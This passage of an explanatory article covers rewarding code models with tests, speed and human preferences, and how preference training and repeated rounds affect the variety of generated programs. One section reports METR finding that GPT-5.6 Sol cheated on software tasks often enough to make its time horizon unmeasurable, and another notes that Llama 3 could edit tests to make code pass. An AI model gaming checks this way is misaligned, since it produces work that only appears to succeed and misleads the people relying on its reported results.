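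People often misjudge how fast code runs, so a developer who cares about speed does better to measure it than to ask them. A reward based only on correctness ignores speed, but speed can be added, since running a program to check its output is also a chance to time it.

### Correct but not accepted

Running a program reveals less about whether other people will want to maintain it. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents, covering 95 problems in three projects. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent tries to fix a real reported problem in an existing project and succeeds if its change passes the project's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

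METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. A rate of 34 per cent, for example, would become 50 per cent. Even with this allowance for strict or inconsistent reviewing, the maintainers would not have accepted about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

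Maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that did not follow the project's conventions. They rejected others because the change did not fix the problem or broke something else, which the tests had missed. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the acceptance rate barely moved, but many attempts went from failing the tests to failing only on quality, which raises a benchmark score without producing more usable changes.

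METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a change after review. METR also thinks better prompting could remove many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use.

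Tests can also be too strict. As OpenAI points out in an analysis of coding benchmarks, developers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to a project) to check that particular change, not to recognise every valid solution. If such a test requires one detail of the original fix, a reward based on it will train a model away from other fixes that work equally well. This was rare in METR's three projects. The maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and METR found that the tests had rejected a valid change for only one problem.

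### Passing without doing the task

A model can also pass an automatic check by exploiting a loophole. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR reports the results of such tests as a time horizon, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time.

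METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. According to R&D World, excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but the result is unfavorable to its model.

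These figures come from an evaluation, where researchers can examine suspicious attempts one by one. Training involves far more attempts, and an undetected cheat earns the same reward as an honest solution, so training makes cheating more likely. Adding tests helps only if the new tests close the loophole, so developers also need a way to check how the model obtained its result.

### Combining tests with judgment

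These weaknesses suggest dividing the work. Tests can check a program's behaviour, measurements can check its speed, and security tools can look for known flaws that most developers would overlook. Human or AI judges would then only need to decide whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and solves the problem honestly. Cursor combines rewards in roughly this way.

Developers must combine the rewards in a way that protects correctness. If a developer adds a test score to a style score, an elegant program that fails may score higher than a clumsy one that works. RLPF avoids this by counting speed only after a program has passed all the tests, and a developer could treat a judge's opinion of style the same way.

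No experiment described so far shows that training on both tests and human judgments works better than training on tests alone. Bai and colleagues trained on human judgments without tests. Zhang, Liu, Yin and Jing and their colleagues trained on the results of tests and software tools without human judgments. A proper comparison would require training copies of the same model on tests alone, on judgments alone and on both, and then having maintainers review the programs.

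Some of the evidence also points to drawbacks. When Yin and colleagues added DPO for low complexity after SFT, five of their six models solved fewer problems with a program that was both correct and simple. The correct programs were often simpler, but DPO may have made them rarer. The labels came from a tool that counts paths through the code. Human labels would bring further problems, because experts barely agree on how many comments a program should have, and the maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted.

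Asking maintainers for a rating instead of a yes-or-no verdict may reduce this noise. METR also asked them how close each change was to being acceptable, and they rated about 85 per cent of the human-written changes as at least 80 per cent of the way there, including many that they rejected. A reward based on such ratings would be higher for a nearly acceptable change than for a useless one, whereas a yes-or-no verdict that rejects both gives them the same reward.

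Judgments about style can do harm when the tests are incomplete, even if style only counts for programs that pass. Suppose the reference model writes the faulty, familiar `max_run` and the correct, unusual version equally often, and the tests include no all-negative list. Both programs pass and receive a reward of 1. With tests alone, the optimal model would write each version half the time, although real training can narrow the range of programs even when their rewards are equal. Now suppose a judge adds 0.3 to the familiar version's reward because it is easier to read. At a beta of 0.1, the odds of the model writing that version rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, so the faulty program makes up 95 per cent of the outputs. If the tests included an all-negative list, the faulty program would fail and receive no reward for either correctness or style.

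## How varied generated code is before and after preference training

In theory, preference training can make a model write nearly the same program every time. Researchers have measured how varied real models' code is by sampling many programs from them and comparing the programs. The results depend heavily on whether they compared wording, syntax, behaviour or algorithms, and on whether they counted programs that don't work.

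### Model solutions and human solutions

In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024), Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran compared code from two models with people's code. They took 100 of the easiest problems on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and 20 correct Python solutions to each by human contestants. To get at least 20 correct programs per problem from each model, they sampled 100 per problem from GPT-4 and 200 from Claude 3 Sonnet, which was less accurate. A program counted as correct if it passed ten test cases.

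They speak of generative monoculture when a model's outputs vary less than human work on the same task:

Dispersion(h(x) | x from the model) < Dispersion(h(x) | x from people)

Here h extracts one attribute of a program x, such as its algorithm or running time, and the dispersion measures how widely that attribute varies. A model can show monoculture in one attribute but not another.

To compare structure, Wu and colleagues used a plagiarism detector, which looks for stretches of code that two programs share. The human solutions had an average similarity of zero on every problem, while GPT-4's scores were very high. One pair of GPT-4 programs in the paper matches almost line for line, apart from variable names such as `last_year_count` and `prev_count`. Both programs count how often each size occurs in last year's list and in this year's, then compare the counts. The detector found that 78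 per cent of one program and 79 per cent of the other was shared code.

To compare algorithms, the researchers had GPT-3.5 label each program from a short list that included "Greedy Algorithms" and "Dynamic Programming". They then compared the labels with the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels two programs share divided by the number of different labels the two have in total. If one program is labelled "sorting" and "greedy" and another only "greedy", the index is 1/2. On most problems, GPT-4's solutions had a high average index, and the human solutions covered a wider range of algorithms. The labels are coarse and sometimes wrong. When the researchers checked 20 programs by hand, the algorithm labels scored an average of 2.5 out of 3, where 2 means acceptable with minor errors.

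GPT-4's programs were more than twice as likely to be correct as the average human submission, and they also ran faster and used less memory. Like GPT-4's programs, Claude 3 Sonnet's solutions were much alike, but they were less efficient than the human ones. A model can therefore produce similar solutions without having found a better method.

The 20 human solutions to a problem come largely from different people, each with their own habits, while the generated solutions all come from one model. A single programmer who solved the same problem 20 times would probably repeat a lot of code too, so the result doesn't show that a model is more repetitive than a person. It matters more when thousands of people ask the same model for code. Wu and colleagues worry that the same vulnerability could then appear in the code of many companies.

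GPT-4's correct programs may be even more alike than the study reports. The paper also prints a low-similarity pair of programs that score a rock, paper, scissors tournament, and it describes both as correct. As printed, though, one lets paper beat scissors, and the other can never declare the second team the winner. If the sample included wrong programs like these, some of the remaining variety came from mistakes.

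Wu and colleagues also conclude that RLHF harms diversity the most, but their evidence for this comes from book reviews. They scored how positive each book's reviews were on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted the books with an average above 0.95. This was 2.8 per cent of books for human reviews, 5.9 per cent for the pretrained Llama 2 model, 44.7 per cent for Vicuna, which is Llama 2 after supervised fine-tuning, and 82.1 per cent for Llama 2's chat version, which went through RLHF. About half of the rise from the pretrained model to the chat version therefore appears with supervised fine-tuning alone. The other half may not be due to RLHF, because different developers trained Vicuna and the chat version on different data.

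The study doesn't compare code from before and after preference training, because it includes no model that had only been pretrained. The researchers tried two open code models, StarCoder and a Code Llama model tuned to follow instructions, but neither produced solutions. In the printed example, StarCoder continued the problem statement with input and output formats, then produced hundreds of line breaks. The code results therefore come from two other models that had finished training, so they can't show which stage of training made the code less varied.

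### Why a higher temperature doesn't restore the missing programs

Wu and colleagues found a large gap in variety between generated code and human solutions at sampling temperatures of both 0.5 and 1.0, even though a higher temperature makes a model's outputs more varied and so more likely to include rarer solutions.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, explain why this happens. They compare a model's distribution of outputs, Q, with a reference distribution, P, which could be the programs that people write. In the simplest version,

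precision = Q(Supp(P)) and recall = P(Supp(Q))

where Supp, the support, is the set of outputs with a probability above zero. Precision is the share of the model's outputs that could have come from the reference. Recall is the share of the reference that the model could produce. A model that writes only one correct program has perfect precision and very low recall, and a model that writes random characters has almost no precision, however varied its outputs are.

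This version can miss a collapse. Suppose that people solve a problem with a loop half the time, by sorting 30 per cent of the time and by recursion 20 per cent of the time, while a model uses a loop 98 per cent of the time and sorting 2 per cent. Its recall is 80 per cent, because even a 2 per cent chance of sorting puts that method in the support. Verine and colleagues therefore use a version that compares the probabilities themselves:

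α(λ) = Σ min(λP(x), Q(x)) and β(λ) = Σ min(P(x), Q(x)/λ)

Here α is precision, β is recall, and the sums run over all outputs. α measures quality when λ is large, and β measures coverage when λ is small. At λ = 1 the two are equal, and in the example both are 0.5 + 0.02 + 0 = 0.52, which reflects how rarely the model sorts.

Sampling at temperature t raises each token's probability to the power 1/t, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a single token decides between the loop and the sort. If the odds favour the loop by 49 to 1 at a temperature of 1, they fall to 7 to 1 at a temperature of 2, and the share of programs that sort rises from 2 to 12.5 per cent.

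But the temperature also affects every other token. Suppose the program has 200 more tokens, and at each position the model gives the right token a probability of 99.99 per cent and a wrong one 0.01 per cent. At a temperature of 1, 98 per cent of programs contain no wrong token. At a temperature of 2, the right token's probability falls to 99.0 per cent at each position, and only 14 per cent of programs contain no wrong token. Working programs that sort then make up 1.7 per cent of all outputs, slightly less than the 2.0 per cent at a temperature of 1. The outputs are more varied, but mostly because more of them are broken programs.

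Verine and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified model of text. As the temperature rises, precision falls, while recall commonly rises at first and then drops below its level at a temperature of 1. The problem is worse when few tokens are acceptable at each position, as is usual in code. When Wu and colleagues had Llama 2's chat model write book reviews at a temperature of 1.5, with no other limit on the choice of tokens, only about half were coherent enough to use. To offer varied working programs, a model has to learn them in training.

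### More behaviours in more similar code

Shypula and colleagues examined how training changes the variety of programs that models write for open-ended tasks. They made 108 such tasks from contest problems. One task is to write a Python function that takes groups of four real numbers, with no instruction about what to compute from them. The researchers sampled 32 programs per task from pretrained, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning (RL) versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, using three prompt styles.

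They define effective semantic diversity in two ways. The simpler formula divides the number of distinct behaviours among the valid programs by the total number of programs K:

diversity by count = (distinct behaviours among valid programs) / K

If 20 of 32 programs are valid and show 12 behaviours between them, the score is 12/32, or 0.375. For their main comparisons, the researchers adopted a formula based on pairs, because the count can mislead when the number of programs under comparison varies:

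diversity by pairs = Σ d(g, g′) / C(K, 2)

The sum runs over all pairs of programs g and g′, and C(K, 2) is the number of pairs. The distance d is 0 if both programs are invalid, or if both are valid and behave identically. Otherwise it is 1.

Every form of training after pretraining raised both validity and effective semantic diversity. The table shows the changes between SFT and the stages that follow it as Cohen's d, which is the change in the average divided by the typical spread of the results. Values above 0.8 or below -0.8 usually count as large.

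| Measure | From SFT to DPO | From SFT to RL |
|---|---|---|
| Share of valid programs | 0.51 (not significant) | 3.19 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 0.39 (not significant) | 2.49 |
| Diversity in syntax | −0.90 | −2.43 |
| Diversity in wording | −0.63 | −1.20 |

When Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, the result for behaviour reversed, with the RL models repeating behaviours much more than the SFT models did (d of about −3).

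A small example shows how all of this can be true at once. Suppose an SFT model writes eight programs for a task. Four crash, and the other four each behave differently. An RL model also writes eight programs, and all of them run, but two behaviours occur twice, which leaves six different ones. The RL model produces more distinct behaviours, even though its valid programs include repeats and the SFT model's don't. Its code could also look more uniform if, for example, all eight programs loop over a list and differ only in the operation they apply to each entry.

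The comparison between SFT and RL covers only three RL models, all from the Tulu 3 family, each tested with three prompts. Shypula and colleagues did not compare Llama's own chat models with the Tulu models, which other developers built from the same base models, because the two groups' training differed in too many ways. The p-value for the rise in effective semantic diversity is 0.004, the lowest that nine comparisons can give with the test they used, so diversity rose in all nine. The result is therefore consistent within one family, but it does not show whether the same holds in others. A d of 2.49 can come from a modest rise if the results vary little from one comparison to the next, so it does not mean that the RL models showed two or three times as many behaviours.

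It is also unclear how much of the result comes from preference training. The paper groups the RL models by algorithm, PPO or GRPO, which doesn't show whether the reward came from preferences or from tests. A model trained with DPO and then PPO counts as a PPO model. The DPO results are better evidence about preference training, because DPO always learns from preference pairs. DPO made the code more uniform in syntax and wording, but any effect on the variety of behaviours was too small to distinguish from chance.

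### What effective semantic diversity measures

In this study, a program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and always returns something. Validity can't mean correctness because open-ended tasks have no right answer. If two programs are meant to average the four numbers, the measure counts two behaviours when one skips the last number by mistake, or when they round the average to different numbers of decimal places. So some of the measured variety may be useless.

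Another problem with the pair-based formula is that, as printed, it counts a valid program and an invalid one as different. If only one of four programs is valid, three of the six pairs count as different and the score is 0.5. Four valid programs, of which three behave alike and one differs, also score 0.5. The simpler formula gives these two sets scores of 0.25 and 0.5. Two valid programs with the same behaviour and two invalid ones score 0.67 by pairs, although they offer the user only one behaviour.

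The researchers' formula for short stories avoids this flaw by multiplying the quality scores of the two stories, so a pair that contains a worthless story adds nothing.

If the study used the formula for code as printed, the share of valid programs affects the diversity score directly. A model whose valid programs all behave identically scores 0.39 if 8 of its 32 programs are valid, 0.52 if 16 are, and 0 if all 32 are. Adding valid programs with the same behaviour raises the score until half the programs are valid, then lowers it. The pretrained models produced very few valid programs, so this flaw alone could explain part of the rise in score over them. It could also have made the rise from SFT to RL look larger or smaller, depending on how many programs were valid at each stage.

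Comparing only valid programs avoids the problem because it involves no mixed pairs. The finding that valid programs repeat each other more after preference training and RL is therefore more reliable than the finding that the total number of behaviours rises.

This is consistent with the comparison with human programmers, which concerned algorithms and structure rather than behaviour. A model could suggest many different things for a program to do and still implement each one the same way every time.

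### Which training stage removes the variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the Olmo 3 family of models through its training stages. Olmo 3's developers publish the training data and the model after each stage. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, sampling 16 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 0.6.

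The versions belong to three lines:

- Think models reason at length before they answer. Their SFT used about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs followed, and then RL with automatically checkable rewards and no KL penalty.
- Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their SFT examples came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Some of their preference pairs carry the verdicts of a GPT model.
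- RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from pretraining to RL.

To measure diversity, the researchers used a network that turns each output into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and computed the average distance between outputs. A score of 0 means that the network detects no difference in meaning between the outputs. Averaged over the 15 tasks, the Think models lost 62 per cent of the pretrained model's diversity at SFT and another 4 per cent at DPO, then regained 4 per cent at RL. The Instruct models were 38 per cent less diverse than the pretrained model after SFT, then lost another 23 per cent of the pretrained model's diversity at DPO and 5 per cent at RL. The RL-Zero models kept 93 per cent.

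Only two of the tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, involve writing programs. The table gives the diversity score and the percentage of problems solved with one attempt and with 16.

| Model | HumanEval diversity | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@16 | MBPP diversity | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 0.411 | 1.6 | 14.0 | 0.291 | 23.9 | 54.0 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 0.112 | 63.4 | 96.3 | 0.111 | 32.3 | 54.8 |
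| Instruct, after DPO | 0.095 | 73.3 | 97.0 | 0.073 | 32.9 | 53.6 |
| Instruct, after RL | 0.093 | 81.2 | 98.2 | 0.069 | 37.8 | 53.2 |
| Think, after SFT | 0.109 | 86.7 | 95.7 | 0.081 | 41.0 | 53.6 |
| Think, after DPO | 0.081 | 86.5 | 95.1 | 0.084 | 40.6 | 52.8 |
| Think, after RL | 0.117 | 87.7 | 95.7 | 0.089 | 44.1 | 58.0 |

On both benchmarks, the models lost most of their diversity before preference training began. After SFT, they had lost about 73 per cent of the pretrained model's diversity on HumanEval and between 62 and 72 per cent on MBPP. DPO removed another 4 to 7 per cent on HumanEval. On MBPP, it removed 13 per cent from the Instruct model and nothing from the Think model.

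The pattern was different on a third code-related task, CRUXEval, in which the model predicts a program's output. The Instruct model kept 91 per cent of the original diversity after SFT but only 28 per cent after DPO. Preference training can therefore remove a lot of diversity when the earlier stage has left a lot of it. DPO might have had a much larger effect on HumanEval if it had come directly after pretraining, so the figures for each stage depend on the order of the stages.

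Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think models' steep fall in diversity to SFT data from only two teachers. This fits the way SFT works, but the study doesn't isolate the cause. The Instruct models started from the Think model after its SFT, rather than from the pretrained model, and regained some diversity when they trained on the broader data. The two lines therefore differ in training sequence as well as data, as the researchers acknowledge.

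Reasoning before answering does not explain the narrow range either. When the researchers had the finished Think model answer without reasoning, its diversity on HumanEval fell further, from 0.117 to 0.060, and its pass@1 fell from 87.7 to 55.6 per cent. The programs became more alike even though more of them were wrong, so greater similarity does not always indicate greater accuracy.

### Variety among correct programs

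Much of the pretrained model's diversity consisted of failures. Its programs solved only 1.6 per cent of HumanEval problems at the first attempt, and any measure that ignores quality will score outputs as varied if they fail in many different ways. Shypula and colleagues found the same problem with a similar network built for code, which gave a pretrained model the highest diversity score although very few of that model's programs ran.

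Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measured diversity among correct programs alone. On HumanEval, this fell only from 0.123 for the pretrained model to 0.091 for the finished Instruct model, so about 90 per cent of the apparent loss came from removing wrong programs. The pretrained model's figure is uncertain because the measure needs two correct programs for the same problem, and the model solved at most 23 of the 164 problems within 16 attempts. The paper also reports a second, much higher accuracy of 18 per cent for this model on HumanEval.

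MBPP is a better basis for comparison because the pretrained model solved about half of its problems within 16 attempts. On MBPP, diversity among correct programs fell from 0.196 in the pretrained model to 0.098 after the Instruct model's SFT, then to 0.059 after DPO and 0.058 after RL. DPO removed about two fifths of the diversity that remained after SFT. In the Think line, diversity was 0.058 after SFT and rose slightly to 0.067 after DPO.

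The paper attributes 38 per cent of the diversity loss on MBPP to real narrowing. Its table implies about 62 per cent for the finished Instruct model, since diversity fell by 0.222 among all programs and by 0.138 among correct ones. The two percentages add up to 100, so the researchers may have reported the wrong share. If so, most of the variety lost on MBPP was among working programs.

The paper's comparison of program structure is hard to use because the scores come from different benchmarks. The score of 0.53 for the Think model's correct programs comes from HumanEval, while the 0.89 for those of the pretrained and RL-Zero models comes from MBPP.

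The RL-Zero models' outputs are much less diverse when only correct programs are counted. The version trained longest on code rewards solved 66.5 per cent of HumanEval problems at the first attempt, and its overall diversity was 0.439, higher than the pretrained model's. The diversity of its correct programs was only 0.071, lower than the finished Instruct model's. Skipping SFT and DPO preserved a wide range of outputs, but on this benchmark most of the variety was among programs that failed.

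All of these studies asked for Python, so they can't show whether a model that is free to choose would always pick the same language. The studies could also miss a strong habit of using the same libraries, because none of their measures records which libraries a program uses.

### Whether lost variety costs solved problems

If training removes useful approaches, a trained model should gain less from repeated attempts than the pretrained one, and this was the case on MBPP. The finished Instruct model led the pretrained model by 13.9 percentage points with one attempt, but trailed it by 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500, after 16 attempts. Training made the model more reliable on problems that the pretrained model could already solve sometimes, but did not increase the number of problems the model could solve.

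DPO accounts for little of this. On MBPP, it raised the Instruct model's pass@1 by 0.6 points and lowered its pass@16 by 1.2, or six problems. On HumanEval, it raised pass@1 by 9.9 points and pass@16 by 0.7. In the Think line, it lowered all four scores by less than a point each. These are single training runs, so differences of a few problems may be chance. The results don't suggest that preference training, as the Olmo developers used it, made the models lose many solutions.

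RL with automatic rewards raised the Think model's pass@16 on MBPP by 5.2 points to 58.0 per cent, which is four points above the pretrained model's score. The same stage slightly lowered the Instruct model's pass@16, so the gain isn't a general effect of the method. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that RL without a KL penalty let the Think model return to solutions that the earlier stages had suppressed, which would explain a return to the pretrained model's level but not a score above it.

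HumanEval is less informative than MBPP. The pretrained model did so much worse on it that it may have failed to produce its answers in the expected format. HumanEval also overlaps noticeably with the training data, while MBPP's overlap is negligible. Among the finished models, Think led on HumanEval with one attempt (87.7 per cent against 81.2) and Instruct led with 16 (98.2 against 95.7). Karouzos and colleagues explain the reversal by saying that Think's additional samples repeat the same solutions. By their own measure, though, Think's programs were more varied on this benchmark (0.117 against 0.093). The average distance between outputs evidently doesn't measure what matters for pass@k, which is whether the model ever produces a working solution to the problems it usually fails.

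The settings also put the pretrained model at a disadvantage. Its developers recommend a temperature of 1.0, but the researchers sampled every model at 0.6 to keep the comparison even. Chen and colleagues had found with Codex that the best temperature rises with the number of attempts, so at a higher temperature the pretrained model could probably have solved more than 54 per cent of MBPP problems within 16 attempts. Sixteen attempts is also a small number for comparing these models. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretrained models overtook models trained on verifiable rewards once the number of samples was large. On MBPP, the pretrained model's score was still rising, from 50.9 per cent with ten attempts to 54.0 with 16, while the finished Instruct model's had nearly levelled off.

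## What changes over successive rounds of training

The Olmo 3 models went through each stage of training once. Many developers instead repeat preference training in rounds, collecting new judgments on the newest model's outputs each time. A preference with a mild effect in one round can have a strong effect after ten, depending on what the developers carry over between rounds.

### How a preference compounds

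One round of fully optimised preference training multiplies the odds of a style by the judges' odds, raised to the power 1/β. If the next round takes the resulting model as its reference and the judges' preferences stay the same, it multiplies the odds by the same factor again. For a style A that a share p of judges prefers,

odds of A after T rounds = odds of A at the start × (p/(1 − p))^(T/β)

T rounds at a given beta therefore have the same effect as one round at beta divided by T. For example, ten conservative rounds at a beta of 1 give the same result as a single round at 0.1.

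This compounding does not occur if every round measures the penalty from the original model, because the reference and the preferences stay the same and so does the optimal model. The table shows the share of outputs in style A when beta is 1, 60 per cent of judges prefer A and the model starts with an even split.

| Rounds | Reference updated each round | Original reference kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
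| 2 | 69% | 60% |
| 5 | 88% | 60% |
| 10 | 98% | 60% |

In practice, training usually stops before the optimum. Later rounds can therefore still change a model whose reference stays fixed, but they bring it closer to the same 60 per cent. The number of rounds also matters less when beta is small. At a beta of 0.1, the first round already raises style A to 98 per cent, so there is little diversity left for a second round to remove.

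New judgments can correct earlier mistakes. Suppose A is the faulty `max_run`, and 70 per cent of judges miss its bug. After five rounds at a beta of 1, with the reference updated each round, A makes up 99 per cent of outputs. Then the judges learn to try all-negative lists, and 95 per cent of them choose the correct program. A falls to 78 per cent of outputs after one more round, 16 per cent after two and 1 per cent after three. With the original reference, it would fall to 5 per cent after the first corrected round, because the earlier rounds don't affect the new optimum.

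This calculation assumes that judges still get to compare the two programs. If a model writes the faulty program 99 per cent of the time, only about 2 in 100 pairs of its outputs contain both programs, compared with 50 in 100 if it writes each program half the time. Once a model has narrowed to one program, judges therefore have few chances to reject that program in favour of the other.

### Starting again from the original model

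Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, compared rounds that continue from the latest model with rounds that restart from the original. They studied personality traits, such as superstitious optimism, instead of code. They trained a small Qwen3 model to show a trait, then ran repeated rounds of DPO in which the preferred output came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original. The reference model was the one that the round started from. Another language model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100.

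The trait grew in many settings when each round continued from the previous round's model, and in some runs it reached an extreme. It mostly did not grow when each round restarted from the original model. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and there the growth stopped after the second round.

The formula predicts this pattern, but the experiment doesn't show whether the starting point or the reference matters more, because restarting changed both. The labels also came from a fixed rule that always favoured the newer model. Real judges might stop preferring a trait once it became extreme, as Roe and colleagues acknowledge.

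The variety of the model's outputs, measured by how widely it spread its probability over possible outputs, at first increased as the trait grew stronger. It fell only in runs where the text lost much of its coherence. By analogy, a code model could add more comments each round while its programs remained varied.

Roe and colleagues also tried plain imitation, fine-tuning the original model in each round on outputs from the previous round's model without selecting among them. Traits usually persisted or faded, and with enough data one trait lasted for at least 20 rounds without growing. Selection changes the result even when every round restarts from the original model, because the chosen outputs pass the preference on to the next model.

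Suppose a model writes code in style A one time in ten, and a reward model always scores A slightly above the alternative. For each prompt, the developers sample ten outputs and keep the highest-scoring one. The chance that at least one of the ten is in style A is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent, so A makes up 65 per cent of the selected examples. A model that imitates them perfectly will write in style A 65 per cent of the time. If the developers repeat the process with that model, nearly all the new examples will be in style A.

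### Rounds with human labels

Meta used this kind of selection to train its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions, trained using reward models that learned from new preference labels, which annotators supplied in weekly batches. The first four versions used only selected samples, and Meta added PPO after that. Each version started again from the base model.

Even with restarting, version 3 became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming lines of poetry, after learning only from samples that version 2 had written. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions and says this largely solved the problem, but it published no figures. Old samples can thus preserve abilities that the newest model has started to lose.

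For each version, Meta measured how often the model's answers beat ChatGPT's on helpfulness and safety, using its own reward models and GPT-4 as judges. With GPT-4 as the judge, the last version won more than 60 per cent of the time. These results are for chat, and Meta's separate human evaluation included no coding prompts.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training that included code, each with new preference labels from people. Only 6.93 per cent of the comparisons were about coding. Annotators compared outputs from two different models for each prompt, so a pair was more likely to contain different approaches. Meta discarded comparisons in which the preferred output was rated only slightly or marginally better. It then trained the reward model on all the labels collected so far, but ran DPO mostly on the latest ones, with a beta of 0.1.

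The researchers give no separate scores for the six rounds, but they report habits they had to correct. Early training data contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, so they removed or rebalanced such examples. This stopped later models from learning the habits from earlier ones.

Human labels were not enough to train Llama 3 for code. Training the largest Llama 3 model on its own generated data didn't help and sometimes made it worse, so Meta had the model write programs and tests for them, ran both, and kept only the examples that passed every check. About 20 per cent of the solutions failed at first but passed after the model revised them.

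When a test failed, however, the model could change either the program or the test. As with the tests that GPT-4 wrote for PLUM, a faulty program could therefore pass a faulty test and enter the next round's training data.

Earlier versions of Llama 3 also graded other code examples for correctness and style, and Meta at first kept only those with full marks. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because this removed too many difficult problems. Meta restored the balance by revising answers to the hardest problems until they earned full marks. Since Meta used all of these methods to train the same models, it's impossible to tell from the account how much human preferences contributed to the code Llama 3 writes.

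### Rounds with automatic labels

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) measured code round by round, but their labels came from checking answers automatically rather than from human preferences. They first fine-tuned three models on 374 MBPP problems. In each later round, they sampled 50 programs per problem from the latest model. They then trained the model to imitate the correct programs (SFT), trained it on pairs of correct and incorrect ones (DPO), or alternated between the two methods.

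The table shows pass@1 on 500 other MBPP problems after the initial fine-tuning and in the best later round, in per cent.

| Model | Initial | Repeated SFT | Repeated DPO | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.0 | 21.4 | 23.6 | 22.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.2 | 35.8 | 37.0 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.2 | 44.8 | 46.4 | 45.6 |

Repeated DPO worked best for all three models, but the gains were small, at 9 to 23 more problems solved out of 500. They are also slightly overstated, because the researchers picked the best round by its score on these same problems. Across all their tasks, which included mathematics and general knowledge, scores levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds.

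Wu, Li and Liu then looked at the problems Mistral solved in later rounds but had failed after the initial fine-tuning. When they gave the earlier model up to 64 attempts, it solved nearly all of them. The later rounds had mostly made the model more likely to give a correct answer it could already produce. We can't tell from this test whether the model lost the ability to solve other problems, because it covers only those the model newly solved.

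Mistral's correct and incorrect answers both became less diverse from round to round. The labels did not rank one correct answer above another, so a fully optimised model would have kept its correct answers in their original proportions. Training must have made them less diverse in some other way, such as by reinforcing whichever correct answers happened to appear most often in the samples. The researchers measured wording, sentence meaning and the variety of equations, and their printed example is a mathematics problem, so their results do not establish that programs lost variety in the same way.

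Another experiment on MBPP found no such loss in repeated attempts. *Exploring Data-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) trains a model on corrected versions of its own wrong programs, without preference pairs. It reports these results, in per cent:

| Rounds | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | New corrected programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.6 | 40.2 | – |
| 1 | 31.6 | 60.6 | 31 |
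| 2 | 32.8 | 64.0 | 10 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 62.6 | 2 |
| 4 | 33.2 | 64.0 | 1 |

Pass@10 rose along with pass@1 and then levelled off. The method had almost run out of new corrections by the third round, so the later rounds could change little. Its corrected programs also gave the model solutions it had failed to write itself, whereas repeated DPO can only choose among programs the model has already written.

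Developers can also keep later rounds useful by adding new problems. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) applies DPO to code repeatedly, using automatically generated labels, and mixes new prompts with the original ones in each round. Any improvement could therefore come from the new problems instead of the additional round.

Preference training can at first increase the benefit of making several attempts at a problem. In *Self-Training with Direct Preference Optimization Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), the first DPO step barely changed pass@1 on reasoning problems but clearly raised pass@10. The paper reports this comparison only for the first round, so it doesn't show whether the benefit lasts in later rounds.

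Cursor reports that Composer 2's average score and its best score among several attempts both rose throughout one long run of reinforcement learning in simulated coding tasks, on held-out problems and on the company's own benchmark. Composer 2 never trained twice on the same prompt, which may have helped. However, the best score can rise even as the programs become more alike, as long as one attempt works. The rewards in this run also did not come from repeated rounds of human comparisons.

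No public measurements appear to track both the quality and the diversity of code across rounds of training on human preferences. A developer could collect them without much difficulty by running a diversity test and a full set of correctness tests after every round. *DivAlgo* (2026), for example, compares the variety of algorithms that different models and sampling methods produce on 1,000 programming problems.

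### Learning from accepted suggestions

The fastest rounds use feedback from programmers as they work. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how Cursor trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update.

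In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability a of being accepted, its expected reward is

0.75a − 0.25(1 − a) = a − 0.25

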